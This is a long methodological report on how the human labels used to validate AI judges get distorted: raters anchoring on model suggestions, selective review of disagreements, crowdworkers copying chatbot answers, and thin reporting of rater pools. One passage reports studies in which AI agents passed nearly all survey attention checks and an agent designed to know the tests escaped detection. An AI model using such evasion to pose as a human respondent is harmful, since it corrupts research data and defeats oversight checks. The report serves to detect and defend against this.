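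The average hides large differences between the experts. One expert's kappa rose only from 0.60 to 0.62, while another's rose from 0.29 to 0.84. Some of this variation may come from differences between the interviews, because no expert labelled the same interview twice. The paper reports an extremely small p-value, but its test treats each paragraph as a separate observation, although only four people took part. The better evidence is that kappa rose for all four experts and agreement rose for all four interviews.

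Unlike the crowdworkers, these experts worked faster with suggestions. They got through 225 words a minute with them and 96 without, excluding one expert who had been interrupted, so a developer would have a reason to offer suggestions.

The suggestions also seem to have narrowed the experts' criteria. In an earlier stage, two of the experts drew up a list of topics while looking at GPT-4's list, and the other two worked unaided. The first pair listed 12 topics and the second listed 27. All four then combined their work into a final list of 20 topics, including five that GPT-4 had missed, such as policing and surveillance. If a developer shows experts a model-written rubric before labelling begins, the experts could overlook criteria that the model missed.

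*A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (2024) compares how professional assessors at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and UMBRELA, a tool that uses GPT-4o, graded the relevance of the same passages to a search topic. The researchers ranked search systems using each set of grades and compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical.

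| Assessors' procedure | Average tau within a topic | Tau after averaging scores over topics |
|---|---|---|
| Graded all passages unaided | 0.55 | 0.89 |
| Graded only passages UMBRELA considered relevant, without seeing its grades | 0.62 | 0.89 |
| Graded only those passages, with UMBRELA's grades in view | 0.72 | 0.87 |

The increase from the first row to the second could occur without anchoring, because assessors cannot disagree about passages they never see. The increase from the second to the third is more likely to reflect the influence of the grades. But each procedure covered a different set of 27 to 30 topics, which the assessors chose themselves, so the topics may explain part of that increase. The assessors also changed some grades. For example, they lowered 182 passages from "perfectly relevant" to "highly relevant".

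The last column shows no sign of influence, so a developer who checked only whether people and the judge ranked systems in the same order would have missed the influence. The study concluded that adding people to the process had no obvious benefit over using UMBRELA alone. Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment*, reply that the study's evidence does not support replacing human assessors.

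Neither of these studies gave crowdworkers the same task and suggestions as the experts, and Schroeder and colleagues leave that comparison to future work. We therefore don't yet know whether experts anchor less than crowdworkers, but the policy experts' results are reason enough not to assume that expertise protects a validation set from anchoring.

### Reviewing only the disagreements

Even when raters label every item without seeing the judge's answers, the judge can still influence the reference labels afterwards if the developer sends back for review only the items on which the judge and the rater disagree. This seems an efficient use of a reviewer's time, since the judge or the rater must be wrong on each of those items.

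Suppose a judge and a rater disagree on 100 of 1,000 items. A reviewer sides with the judge on 50 of them, and the developer changes those labels to match the judge's. Agreement rises from 90% to 95%. It could not have fallen, because only disagreements were reviewed. Deciding the 100 disagreements by coin toss would also give about 95%, and tossing again for the remaining 50 would give about 97.5%.

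As with adjudication between two raters, the reviewer never sees the errors that the judge and the rater share. Suppose the reviewer was right about every disputed item, but the judge and the rater had made the same mistake on 60 of the 900 items they agreed on. The judge is then right on 840 of the agreed items and 50 of the disputed ones, so its accuracy is 89% rather than 95%.

Medical researchers call this practice discrepant resolution or discrepant analysis. They compare a new diagnostic test with an older, imperfect one and retest only the patients on whom the two disagree. In its 2007 *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests*, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rejects the resulting figures and calls the method "a more complicated wrong solution" to the problem of an imperfect standard.

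In the guidance's example, the two tests agree on 211 of 220 patients, or 95.9%. Researchers then use a more reliable third test on the nine disagreements, and its result matches the new test's on eight of them. If they correct the old test's results accordingly, apparent agreement rises to 99.5%, although nobody has retested the other 211 patients.

According to the FDA, an unbiased estimate of accuracy requires a trustworthy reference standard and a check of at least some cases on which the two tests agreed. For the AI judge, the reviewer could check a random sample of 90 of the 900 agreed items. If six were wrong, the developer would estimate 60 shared errors in total and an accuracy of 89%. The 95% confidence interval would run from about 83% to 92%, so even this small sample would show that an accuracy estimate of 95% was too high.

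Some diagnostic studies still revise their figures after investigating discrepant results. *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel* investigated 62 such results and then reported that agreement on positive cases had improved to 95.3%. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* also investigated its discrepancies but did not change its original figures, so readers can learn from the review without mistaking it for a measure of accuracy.

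Researchers who validate AI judges have been just as inconsistent. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) advises social scientists to inspect disagreements between the model and the human labels, correct or exclude the clear errors, and recalculate agreement after each round. This is a sensible way to find bad labels and vague instructions. But as in the policy loop, agreement recalculated on the same items is not a fair test.

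In *DyMT-ESB* (2026), a study of social bias in chatbot conversations, annotators first labelled independently. They then reviewed the items where they disagreed with the judge, saw its label and reasoning, and decided whether the label was acceptable. They accepted it in many cases. This procedure combines selective review with anchoring, and it sets a lower standard by asking whether a label is acceptable rather than which label is best. The paper warns readers not to treat the second round as an independent measure of agreement.

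In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), a member of the research team reviewed items on which either of two judges disagreed with a benchmark's labels, along with some control items. The reviewer did not see the existing labels. The paper calls the corrected accuracy "a sensitivity analysis, not a new accuracy". Hiding the labels prevents anchoring but not selection bias, because an item that both judges got wrong in the same way as the benchmark may never reach the reviewer.

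Selective review can work when the developer only wants to know which of two judges is more accurate. If both judges give the same answer to an item, they are either both right or both wrong, so the item cannot affect the difference in their accuracy. A reviewer who correctly labels every item the judges disagree on can therefore measure that difference exactly for the validation set, but not the accuracy of either judge.

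### When unaided raters miss errors

The case for showing raters a model's output is strongest when people working alone miss much of what they are supposed to find. *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023) points out that assessors may not know enough to see a connection, such as the relevance of diabetes to the topic of child trafficking. It calls for research on how assessors perform when they see a model's reasoning, but warns that they would have to notice when that reasoning was made up.

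In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024), two experts labelled examples without seeing the original label or a model's prediction, then discussed their disagreements. Of the labels they revised, 69.3% changed in the same direction, which the paper presents as evidence that contradictions are hard to spot at first.

*WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of what text reveals about its speaker, found a similar pattern. Human annotators were usually right when they assigned an attribute, with precision above 0.9 for eight of nine labels, but their recall was often about 0.5. A model caught some of the cases they missed. For example, it took the Italian for "This doesn't look vegetarian!" as evidence that the speaker was vegetarian. The recall figure comes from a subset chosen because of disagreements, where missed cases are likely to be unusually common, so the annotators' recall on the whole collection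 was probably higher.

AI suggestions can also make raters more accurate without making them passive. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021), students who saw a model's suggestions agreed more with one another and were more accurate than students who did not, and they corrected many of the model's mistakes. The gain in accuracy is stronger evidence that the suggestions helped, because agreement would also rise if the students all copied the same errors.

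Seeing an AI judge's suggestions can make human labels more accurate but still misleading as a test of that judge. Suppose 20 of 100 medical answers contain an error, and a physician working alone finds ten of them. The judge finds 16, including eight of the physician's ten, with no false alarms. The physician then checks the judge's flags and adds the eight errors they had missed, for a total of 18.

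| Reference label | Errors in the reference | Judge's precision | Judge's recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician alone | 10 | 50% | 80% |
| Physician after checking the judge's flags | 18 | 100% | 89% |
| All actual errors | 20 | 100% | 80% |

The physician's own labels make half of the judge's correct flags look like false alarms. The assisted labels fix this but overstate recall, because they leave out the two errors that both the physician and the judge missed. The developer could use the assisted labels to assess the judge's flags and the physician's original labels to estimate recall. That estimate is reliable only if the judge is as good at finding errors the physician missed as errors the physician noticed. If the physician and the judge both tend to find the obvious errors, the estimate will be too high, and only a search of the answers that neither flagged would reveal this.

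### Safeguards and how well they work

Dietz, Clarke and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, call uncritical approval of a model's labels the "Rubber-Stamp Effect" and expect it to worsen as assessors tire. The most direct protection is for raters to record a label before they see the model's. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tested this order in two experiments using simulated criminal cases. Participants judged defendants either before or after receiving advice from a supposed AI system, and incorrect advice influenced them. According to the University of New Hampshire's *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?*, showing the system's assessment first usually led people to agree with it even when it was wrong.

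*WhoSaidIt* used the same protection and revealed the model's output only after annotators had made their initial judgments. One objection, from the University of New Hampshire page, is that blind labelling leaves people without support on a difficult task, so they tire, overlook details and interpret the rubric differently. A developer can address much of this objection by letting raters revise their labels after seeing the model's, and by keeping both versions. The developer can then use the first version to validate the judge and the second where accuracy matters more than independence.

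Warnings may help when a blind first label is impractical. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that in experiments with non-experts on a simulated medical task, a warning reduced how much they adopted an AI system's bias. The crowdworkers in New York showed that it is not enough to tell people only that a suggestion came from AI.

A control sample labelled without AI suggestions can measure anchoring, though it cannot prevent it. Dietz, Clarke and colleagues recommend comparing fully manual labels with labels people produced by checking a model's labels. Schroeder and colleagues and Choi and colleagues made essentially this comparison on real labelling tasks, and both found large effects. The developer should assign items to the two conditions at random. If the judge agreed with about 70% of the human labels on 200 unaided items, the margin of error would be about six points,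 small enough to detect a rise to 85% when labellers see suggestions. The developer should report the judge's agreement with the unaided labels.

Dietz, Clarke and colleagues also suggest planting wrong labels among the model's suggestions and rewarding raters who catch them. They borrowed the idea from security work and did not test it on raters. A randomly flipped label may be easier to spot than the judge's real mistakes, which may be plausible. Planted errors would be more informative if they copied mistakes a judge had actually made.

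They should also include serious mistakes, because people don't necessarily catch those more often. In *Putting a human in the loop*, participants could adjust an algorithm's estimates of how well other people had performed. They changed 64% of the estimates with smaller errors and 60% of those with large ones, and when they did change an estimate, they adjusted the worst ones by less. A developer therefore can't assume that human review misses only minor errors.

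*Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Dietz, 2026) proposes instead that people decide what evidence matters before the model gives any verdict. An expert reads system responses in random order, without the systems' names, and highlights or notes the information that a good answer should contain or avoid. For a report on avocado farming in Mexico, this might be the rise in crime that followed growing demand. A language model rewrites the note as a question and checks every response for the answer. The expert can see which passages match and edit the question before accepting it.

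Every criterion in this method comes from a human, and a developer can trace each score to a passage. But Dietz presents a prototype and reports no user study, so it is unknown whether the method reduces anchoring in practice. Experts who build their criteria from existing responses may forget information that no system mentioned. They also see the model's matches while editing the question, and could gradually reword it to suit what the model finds. People need to check the model's matches too, and should decide whether a response contains the information before they see the model's answer.

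## Paid raters who use AI without saying so

A developer who shows raters an AI judge's suggestions knows which labels the suggestions may have affected and can compare them with labels from an unaided group, as Schroeder and colleagues did. When raters consult a chatbot on their own, the developer can't make this comparison, because the developer doesn't know which labels came from a model, which model it was, or what the rater would have answered alone. Some raters the developer believes to be independent may therefore be submitting answers from models closely related to the judge.

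### How copied labels change the score

Suppose a judge agrees with independent raters on 70% of items, and with raters who paste in a similar model's answer on 95%. If 30% of the pool copies and everyone labels the same number of items, the measured agreement is:

0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 95% = 77.5%

The developer can't correct this figure without knowing what share of raters copied. A measured 77.5% would mean about 76% agreement with independent raters if 10% copied, but 60% if half did.

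As with developer-supplied suggestions, the human-human baseline rises less than the judge's score. Suppose independent raters agree with each other and with copiers on 70% of items, while copiers agree with each other on 95%. Two raters drawn at random are both copiers only 9% of the time, so the baseline rises to about 72%. A judge that would match the baseline in a pool without copiers now exceeds it by five points.

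A latent-truth model can make matters worse by rating the copiers, who share their errors, as the most competent people in the pool.

### The first estimates

*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) made the first estimate of how often crowd workers use AI without saying so. The researchers paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk $1 to summarise a medical abstract in about 100 words, and received 46 distinct summaries from 44 people. To find the AI-written ones, they trained a classifier on summaries by ChatGPT and summaries that people had written for a 2019 study. It flagged 46% of the new summaries at a threshold of 50% probability of AI authorship, and 33% at a threshold of 98%.

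With so few summaries, the 95% confidence intervals for the two figures together range from 20% to 61%. Keystroke records gave the classifier some support. At the stricter threshold, it flagged none of the summaries that workers typed without pasting anything, but there were only five. The researchers also chose a task that is laborious for people and easy for a chatbot, so the rate may not apply to other work.

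In the follow-up study, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) estimated that about a third of 168 Prolific workers used AI for the same task. They then randomly assigned another 720 workers to different combinations of requests and obstacles meant to prevent it. AI use was 27.6% with no preventive measures, 24.0% with a direct request not to use it, 24.1% with pasting disabled, and 15.8% with both. Asking workers afterwards helped little, since only 11 of the 31 caught by the most reliable checks, such as looking for pasted text from ChatGPT's interface, admitted using AI.

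### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Newer studies have mostly examined online surveys. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed 250 people about drones and privacy in July and August 2025. They flagged participants who copied survey text and pasted text from elsewhere, who pasted at least once per open-ended question, or who admitted using AI. On the standard version of the survey, the researchers flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 84% on Mechanical Turk. All 150 Prolific participants denied using AI, including the five who were flagged. The researchers could not confirm who had used it.

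These checks look mainly for people who get help with their answers, but software can also complete a survey by itself. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that passed 99.8% of standard attention checks. Passing such a check is no longer good evidence that a person is answering, although the experiment doesn't show how many agents are taking surveys. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that completing one survey is much easier than maintaining an account on a platform that checks identities and tracks behaviour over time. One of these researchers works for Prolific and another used to advise it.

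Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, tested for AI agents on seven platforms. They first gave their tests to 211 people in person and kept the five that people rarely failed but commercial agents often failed. Of the people, 2.4% failed at least one of the five, while every agent working from a simple prompt did. An agent whose designer knew all the tests escaped detection, but it cost $6.23 per survey, and participants earned $1. The tests may miss people who use AI only to improve their own answers.

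Prolific has also funded a study, described in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* Its lead author, a Prolific employee, suspects that the flagged responses came from old-fashioned scripted bots because the responses showed poor comprehension. Westwood told Retraction Watch that Prolific had a financial stake in the result and that outsiders could not check its detection tool.

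| Study | What it counted | Mechanical Turk | Other platforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and Malkin | Suspicious pasting or admitted AI use | 84% | 8% (Prolific) |
| Zhang, Walatka and colleagues | Failing any of five tests for AI agents | 41% | 6% (Prolific) to 20% (Qualtrics) |
| Prolific's study, from Retraction Watch | Text flagged by Prolific's tool | 16% | Under 1% (12 companies combined) |

The studies counted different things, which probably explains much of the difference in their results, but all three found that suspicious responses were by far the most common on Mechanical Turk. If raters copied labels as often as Xu and Malkin's participants were flagged, the judge in the earlier example would score 72% on Prolific and 91% on Mechanical Turk. Mechanical Turk announced that it would stop accepting new customers at the end of July 2026, but developers may still be using validation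 sets labeled there.

### Choosing a label leaves little trace

A written answer can reveal AI use through its style, its length or signs that it was pasted rather than typed. A label is a single click, so a rater can photograph the item with a phone, ask a chatbot and click on its answer without pasting anything. Researchers' experience of the problem comes mainly from writing tasks. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) surveyed people who run crowdsourcing studies, but included questions about signs of AI use only for those whose participants had written free text.

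Raters may use AI less often to choose labels than to write text, because clicking a label takes little effort. They should be more tempted to use it when they have to read two long medical answers before clicking. Tests for autonomous agents also apply to labeling, since an agent that completes the whole task chooses the labels too, but they would probably not detect a person who consults a chatbot and then clicks.

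Signs of AI use in a rater's writing are also weak evidence that the rater used AI to choose labels. Xu and Malkin's survey included a multiple-choice comprehension question that three current chatbots all answered correctly. Only 67% of the suspected AI users got it right, compared with 91% of everyone else. Xu and Malkin suggest that some participants used AI for the written answers and clicked carelessly through the rest. In a validation set, careless clicks would usually lower a judge's agreement with the raters, whereas labels copied from AI would raise it.

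A developer could ask raters for a short written reason with each label, which would leave more evidence of AI use. But a rater might choose the label without help and have a chatbot write only the reason. A suspicious explanation is therefore grounds for having someone else relabel the item, not proof that the label was copied from a chatbot.

### Scoring raters without correct answers

Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, developed a method that needs only the labels. It builds on peer prediction, which scores people by how well their answers match other people's when nobody knows the correct ones. In the simplest case, with two labels, a rater's score is:

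P(same label as a peer on the same item) − P(same label as a peer on two different items)

The second term removes credit for agreement that comes from habit. A rater who calls everything toxic agrees with a peer as often on different items as on the same item, and so scores zero. But two raters who copy the same model agree far more often on the same item than on different items, so they score very well.

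To remove this credit, the developer also labels the items with a model, and compares two different items only if the model gave both the same label. Suppose the model labels 50 of 100 comments toxic. Two honest raters each agree with the model on 60% of the comments in each half and with each other on 80%. Two copiers repeat the model's labels exactly.

| Pair of raters | Ordinary score | Score after conditioning on the model's label |
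|---|---|---|
| Two honest raters | 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30 | 0.80 − 0.52 = 0.28 |
| Honest rater and copier | 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10 | 0.60 − 0.60 = 0 |
| Two copiers | 1.00 − 0.50 = 0.50 | 1.00 − 1.00 = 0 |

Among the comments the model labeled toxic, the copiers label every one toxic, so their labels match just as often on different comments as on the same one. The honest raters keep most of their score because they agree about which of those comments the model got wrong.

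### When conditioning works

Real copiers may use a different model from the developer's, or get a different answer from the same one. Zhang, Pang and colleagues' strongest guarantee is that honest work scores at least about as well as any form of cheating. It requires that, once the developer knows its own model's label, a copied label carries almost no further information about the correct answer or about other copied labels. A weaker condition requires only that two honest raters' labels remain more closely related than those of two copiers, or of a copier and an honest rater. This protects against what the paper calls naive strategies, in which people label some items honestly and copy or guess the rest.

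The paper regards other strategies as complex and impractical, but it seems quite ordinary for a rater to use one of them by forming an opinion, looking at a chatbot's answer and adopting that answer only when it seems plausible. This combines the rater's own judgment with the chatbot's on the same item. Anchoring could easily produce such labels, and the weaker guarantee does not cover them.

Zhang, Pang and colleagues checked both conditions on Mechanical Turk workers' judgments of whether 3,459 social media comments were hateful, offensive or toxic, and on Prolific workers' comparisons of 10,461 pairs of chatbot answers. The stronger condition failed because separate answers from the same model remained related even after conditioning on a third. The weaker one generally held when the developer and the copiers used the same model. When they used different models, much more of the correlation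 between copied labels and human labels often remained after conditioning.

The researchers then replaced some of the workers with simulated cheats that copied GPT-4, answered at random, or nearly always gave the most common label. The table shows the probability that a randomly chosen original worker scores higher than a randomly chosen cheat, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Labels | Dawid-Skene | Ordinary peer prediction | With conditioning |
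|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Offensive | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Toxic | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Preferred answer | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.85 |

Conditioning helped only slightly on the comments but a lot on preferences, the labels that developers often collect to validate judges. In the worst tenth of simulated pools on the preference task, Dawid-Skene scored 0.41 or less, so it ranked the cheats above the original workers more often than not. With conditioning, the worst tenth scored 0.77 or less.

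These results are probably optimistic. The developer's labels came from GPT-4, the same model the copiers used, but a real developer would have to guess which model that was. The simulation also treated all the original workers as honest, though some may have been cheating.

The method gives no credit for agreeing with the developer's model, so an honest rater whose judgments match the model's will score about as badly as a rater who copies them. Removing low scorers would then remove some of the people most likely to agree with a judge similar to that model, which could make a good judge look worse. A developer who uses the scores should report the judge's agreement with the raters both before and after removing the low scorers.

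### Crowdworkers, experts and staff

Almost all of this evidence concerns people on online platforms. They earn a fixed amount per task, so finishing faster raises their hourly pay, and the developer usually can't see them work.

Much less is known about experts. They often rate long items, which gives them a reason to use a chatbot. Zhang, Pang and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Liang and colleagues as evidence that academics use language models in peer review. Peer review is a writing task, so the study doesn't show how often a physician or lawyer would copy a label from a chatbot. The word "expert" may also be a poor guide to how likely a rater is to use AI. In the preference data, two of the four labels for each pair came from people described as experts, but they too were recruited through Prolific.

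None of the prevalence studies covers in-house staff. Salaried employees gain less from rushing, and their employer can set rules and see which tools they use. But they may already have a chatbot open for other work and see nothing wrong with asking it for a second opinion. Until someone measures how often this happens, developers have no good basis for assuming that staff labels are free of AI help.

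### Prevention and supervised labelling

Asking raters not to use AI is easy, and Xu and Malkin found encouraging but inconclusive evidence that it works. The share of flagged Prolific participants fell from 8% to zero, a difference of only four people. Disabling pasting on Mechanical Turk worked less well. At least 27% of participants still appeared to use AI, and 29% gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open-ended question. Disabling pasting would help even less when raters only click on labels.

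In *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026) consider live video sessions, in which participants answer aloud, the most secure option but a labour-intensive one. The labour is less of a problem for a small validation set. Three raters would each need about an hour, at a little over a minute per item, to produce the 150 labels that can be enough for the alternative annotator test.

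A developer who needs more labels could supervise a random part of the work as a control sample, but the sample has to be fairly large. With 200 supervised and 200 unsupervised labels, the margin of error on the difference is about nine percentage points, so the developer could easily miss a rise from 70% to 77.5%. With 600 of each, the margin falls to about five points.

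## What published validations say about their raters

Readers can assess a rater pool only from what the researchers report about it. The fullest evidence on reporting comes from healthcare, where Li, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework*, examined 49 studies that used AI judges. (This is a separate work from the 2026 healthcare review by Li, Li and colleagues.)

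### Counting raters in 49 healthcare studies

The researchers searched six databases for work published between January 2020 and January 2026 and found 11,727 records after removing duplicates. A keyword filter cut these to 721, and two reviewers independently screened the titles and abstracts. Thirty-three studies qualified, and a search of citations, preprints and conference proceedings added 16 more.

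| People involved | Studies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 26.5% |
| 1 to 4 | 21 | 42.9% |
| 5 to 19 | 10 | 20.4% |
| 20 or more | 5 | 10.2% |

The median was three people among the 36 studies that involved any.

The first row is easy to misread because it seems to include studies that did not report how many raters they used. The review's study-by-study table reproduces all four totals if the row's 13 studies are five with no human raters and eight marked "not specified". Three of those eight have an agreement score, so their researchers compared the judge with something, but the table does not show whose labels they used. Conversely, one of the 21 studies in the second row involved two people who worked on the data but nobody who checked the judge.

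Li and colleagues count three kinds of work as expert involvement: creating or annotating a reference standard, rating the same outputs as the judge, and reviewing a sample of the judge's outputs afterwards without comparing labels item by item. They consider the first kind strongest because it gives an independent standard. But a rating is also independent if the expert gives it without seeing the judge's verdict, and expert-written model answers do not by themselves show that the judge applies them correctly. The third kind is the weakest because reviewers who see the judge's output first may anchor on it.

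A large panel may also include people with very different knowledge. Of the five studies with 20 or more people, HealthBench used 262 physicians and MedHELM used 49 clinicians from 14 specialties. A third had 11 experts and 10 computer scientists, so counting only the experts would move it to the row for 5 to 19 people. That study describes the only system in operational use among the 49 studies reviewed, but the review's table gives no agreement score for its judge. Six of the 49 studies did not state their raters' credentials.

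The 2024 experiment by Szymanski and colleagues also had a large panel, with 20 subject experts and 20 lay users. According to the review, its AI judges agreed with the lay users 80% of the time and with the experts 64% to 68% of the time. Reporting only the total of 40 raters and one average agreement rate would hide this difference.

The 49 studies may report more about their raters than most papers. Of the 721 records that passed the keyword filter, 422 did so by matching a search pattern for agreement between raters. Papers that use an AI judge only as a tool for another purpose were less likely to pass, and they have less reason to describe its validation in detail. Healthcare also has more reason than most fields to involve experts, so these counts are a poor guide to practice elsewhere.

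### Researchers as their own raters

Comparisons of crowdworkers, experts and users tend to leave out researchers, who are often the easiest raters to find. In *Adapt or Calibrate?*, Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi (2026) relied on one of themselves as the rater. They studied how many AI answers to questions about medical images a hospital could accept without review. Their judge, GPT-5 mini, was given the image, the question, the benchmark's answer and the AI system's response, and marked the response correct or incorrect.

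One author with no clinical expertise checked the judge on free-form answers by labelling 200 responses without seeing the judge's verdicts. The author and the judge agreed on 96.5% of the responses (kappa 0.93). The paper states that "no clinician reviewed the labels".

This is reasonable evidence that the judge compares a response with the benchmark's answer much as a careful lay reader would. That comparison often takes little medical knowledge, but it takes some when the reader must decide whether two technical terms mean the same thing. All seven disagreements fell in four types of question that supplied only 45 of the 200 responses, and without a clinician nobody can say which side was right. The check also can't show whether the benchmark's answers are correct, or whether a response that matches them would be safe to act on.

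The high agreement partly reflects how the researchers chose the sample. The judge had accepted half of the 200 sampled responses, but it accepted only 18% of all free-form responses to the pathology questions. In the pathology sample, the author agreed with 49 of 50 acceptances and overturned three of 50 rejections. (The paper's text states that the author overturned 94% of all the judge's rejections, but its table shows that the author upheld 94%.) If these rates hold for all the free-form pathology responses, the judge rejected about 22% of the responses the author would have accepted. Because this estimate depends on only three overturned rejections, the true figure could plausibly be between 6% and 43%.

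Khanmohammadi and colleagues argue that a strict judge makes their results conservative, because it counts some correct answers as errors. That is true only if the author was right to accept the responses that the judge rejected. If a clinician would have rejected some responses that both the author and the judge accepted, the results could be too optimistic.

The same author also helped check the judge on 128,613 answers to closed questions, mostly multiple choice. A program compared each answer with the answer key, and its result differed from the judge's on 2,682. The author reviewed 150 of these and agreed with the judge on 91.3%, which gives a projected overall error rate of 0.18%. Like discrepant resolution, this calculation assumes that the judge was right whenever it agreed with the program. The assumption is safer here than usual, because a program that matches answers to a key is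 unlikely to make the same mistakes as a language model.

Authors have some advantages as raters. They know what the label is supposed to mean, and they can't earn more per hour by rushing. When they invent the property they measure, they have much the same standing to interpret it as a policy's author has to interpret the policy. In the study of models that describe their own hidden habits, for example, the researchers could reasonably decide what counted as a match.

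But authors usually want their method to work, and they have often written the judge's prompt. An author and a judge may agree because they share an interpretation that the written instructions do not convey to anyone else. Hiding the judge's verdicts from the author does not prevent this. Such a shared interpretation may be one reason the judge in that study agreed much better with the first author than with the volunteers. Having an outsider rate a sample of the items using the written instructions would show how much the agreement depends on the author. The outsider needs medical training if the claim is medical.

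### Agreement with labels that may not be valid

In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni and colleagues argue that researchers rely too much on agreement with human raters, whoever those raters are. They draw on measurement theory, which social scientists developed to test whether a score reflects an abstract concept such as democracy. A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives similar results, and valid if the results reflect the concept. Careless raters mainly reduce reliability, while raters who all grade the wrong thing reduce validity even if they agree perfectly.

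When a judge agrees with people, it shows convergent validity, meaning that its scores correlate with another measure of the same concept. This is useful only if the other measure is valid, and the paper questions whether human labels always are. It cites a survey of twenty years of human evaluation, which found vague instructions and criteria that researchers defined inconsistently or not at all. It also cites interviews in which practitioners were unclear about what expertise their raters needed.

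Other kinds of validity require more from raters. Content validity requires labels to cover every relevant part of the concept. Labels for the quality of nutrition advice would lack it if the raters never considered whether a diet was safe. Discriminant validity requires labels for one quality not to measure another, so accuracy labels that really record fluency would lack it. Predictive validity requires labels to predict an outcome that matters, such as whether people who followed the advice were better off. A judge could match its raters on every item and still reproduce any of these faults in their labels.

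This is a position paper based on commonly cited work, so it does not show how often human labels are invalid. The objection is also weaker when raters only compare answers with a sound answer key. Still, the paper explains why a kappa is hard to interpret without knowing who the raters were and what they were asked to grade.

*LLJ Cards*, which has three of the same authors, turns this kind of concern into 45 questions for people who build or use AI judges. Several have a bearing on the choice of raters:

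- Who is the intended audience of the evaluation? A summary that will inform a medical decision needs different criteria, and probably different raters, from a summary of book reviews.
- Whose values do the criteria embed? Chehbouni and colleagues give the example of a project that left "harmlessness" undefined to encourage diversity. Later work found that preference datasets still tend to reflect Western and majority views.
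- Do the researchers present results that are not aggregated? This could mean separate agreement figures for different groups of raters, although the question does not specify them.

The cards also include questions about the background of the people using the judge, and suggest that they disclose their training and characteristics such as nationality, race, gender and class. These people may not be the raters. None of the 45 questions directly covers who supplied the human labels, how many people rated each item or how the researchers settled disagreements. A developer could answer every question without revealing that all the labels came from one colleague. The gap is surprising because the paper criticises datasets that omit their annotators' demographics.

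### Rules on who must validate a judge

Regulators could specify who must label a judge's validation set, but Li and colleagues report no such rule in the three official sources they discuss. By their account, FDA guidance on AI-enabled medical devices that change over time requires continuing evaluation, the EU's AI Act requires transparency and human oversight for medical AI, and World Health Organization guidance on large AI models warns about false output and excessive trust in automation.

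OpenAI says that policy experts label the examples for its moderation policies, and it published HealthBench, the benchmark involving 262 physicians. Both accounts describe OpenAI's own practice and are not requirements for anyone else.

The MedJUDGE framework that Li and colleagues propose sets requirements for raters based on how much harm a mistake could do. For judges used in research and education, raters need relevant training. For judges that affect patients indirectly, raters should be board-certified or equivalent. For judges that inform decisions about care, raters should be subspecialists from several institutions, and people who help develop the judge should not also validate it. Nobody has yet tested the framework in clinical use.

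Under MedJUDGE, developers would add raters until each new one changed the agreement statistic by less than, for example, 0.05, instead of recruiting a set number. This avoids an arbitrary minimum, but the statistic can stabilize at a wrong value. If raters from the same hospital shared a blind spot, it could settle quickly, and adding more raters from that hospital would not correct it.

### A model disclosure

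A developer can fully describe the raters in about a page. The invented validation below tests a judge that decides whether a pharmacy chatbot's answers are safe and whether they are clear.

| Item | What the developer reports |
|---|---|
| Answers | 200 drawn at random from one month's use, plus 40 already known to contain a dangerous error |
| Raters | Six pharmacists and one author for safety; 30 customers for clarity, half of them aged 65 or over |
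| Selection | Pharmacists answered a notice from a professional body, and none works for the developer. The developer invited 400 recent chatbot users at random and accepted the first 15 volunteers in each age group |
| Ratings per random answer | Three pharmacists, the author, three customers under 65 and three aged 65 or over |
| Combination | Majority vote of the pharmacists for safety. Customers' labels stay separate by age group, and the author's labels do not enter the reference |
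| AI help | None during rating, which took place in supervised sessions without the judge's verdicts in view. A language model drafted the instructions, and two other pharmacists revised them |
| Exclusions | None; the developer publishes every original label |

The developer then reports raw agreement on the 200 random answers for each group.

| Raters | Question | Judge with individual raters | Raters with one another |
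|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacists | Safe? | 88% | 90% |
| Author | Safe? | 95% | Only one rater |
| Customers under 65 | Clear? | 81% | 80% |
| Customers aged 65 or over | Clear? | 70% | 79% |

The judge matches the pharmacists' majority label on 180 of the 200 answers (90%). However, the majority fails only 24 answers, and the judge catches 14 of them. It also fails 10 answers that the majority passes, so kappa is about 0.53. The judge does better on the 40 answers with known errors, catching 36 (95% confidence interval 76% to 97%), perhaps because those errors are more obvious than the ones in everyday use.

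If the developer had used only the author's labels, the headline safety figure would have been 95%. Reporting the rule for combining labels also matters, because changing the rule lowered one medical judge's score from 0.83 to about 0.51.

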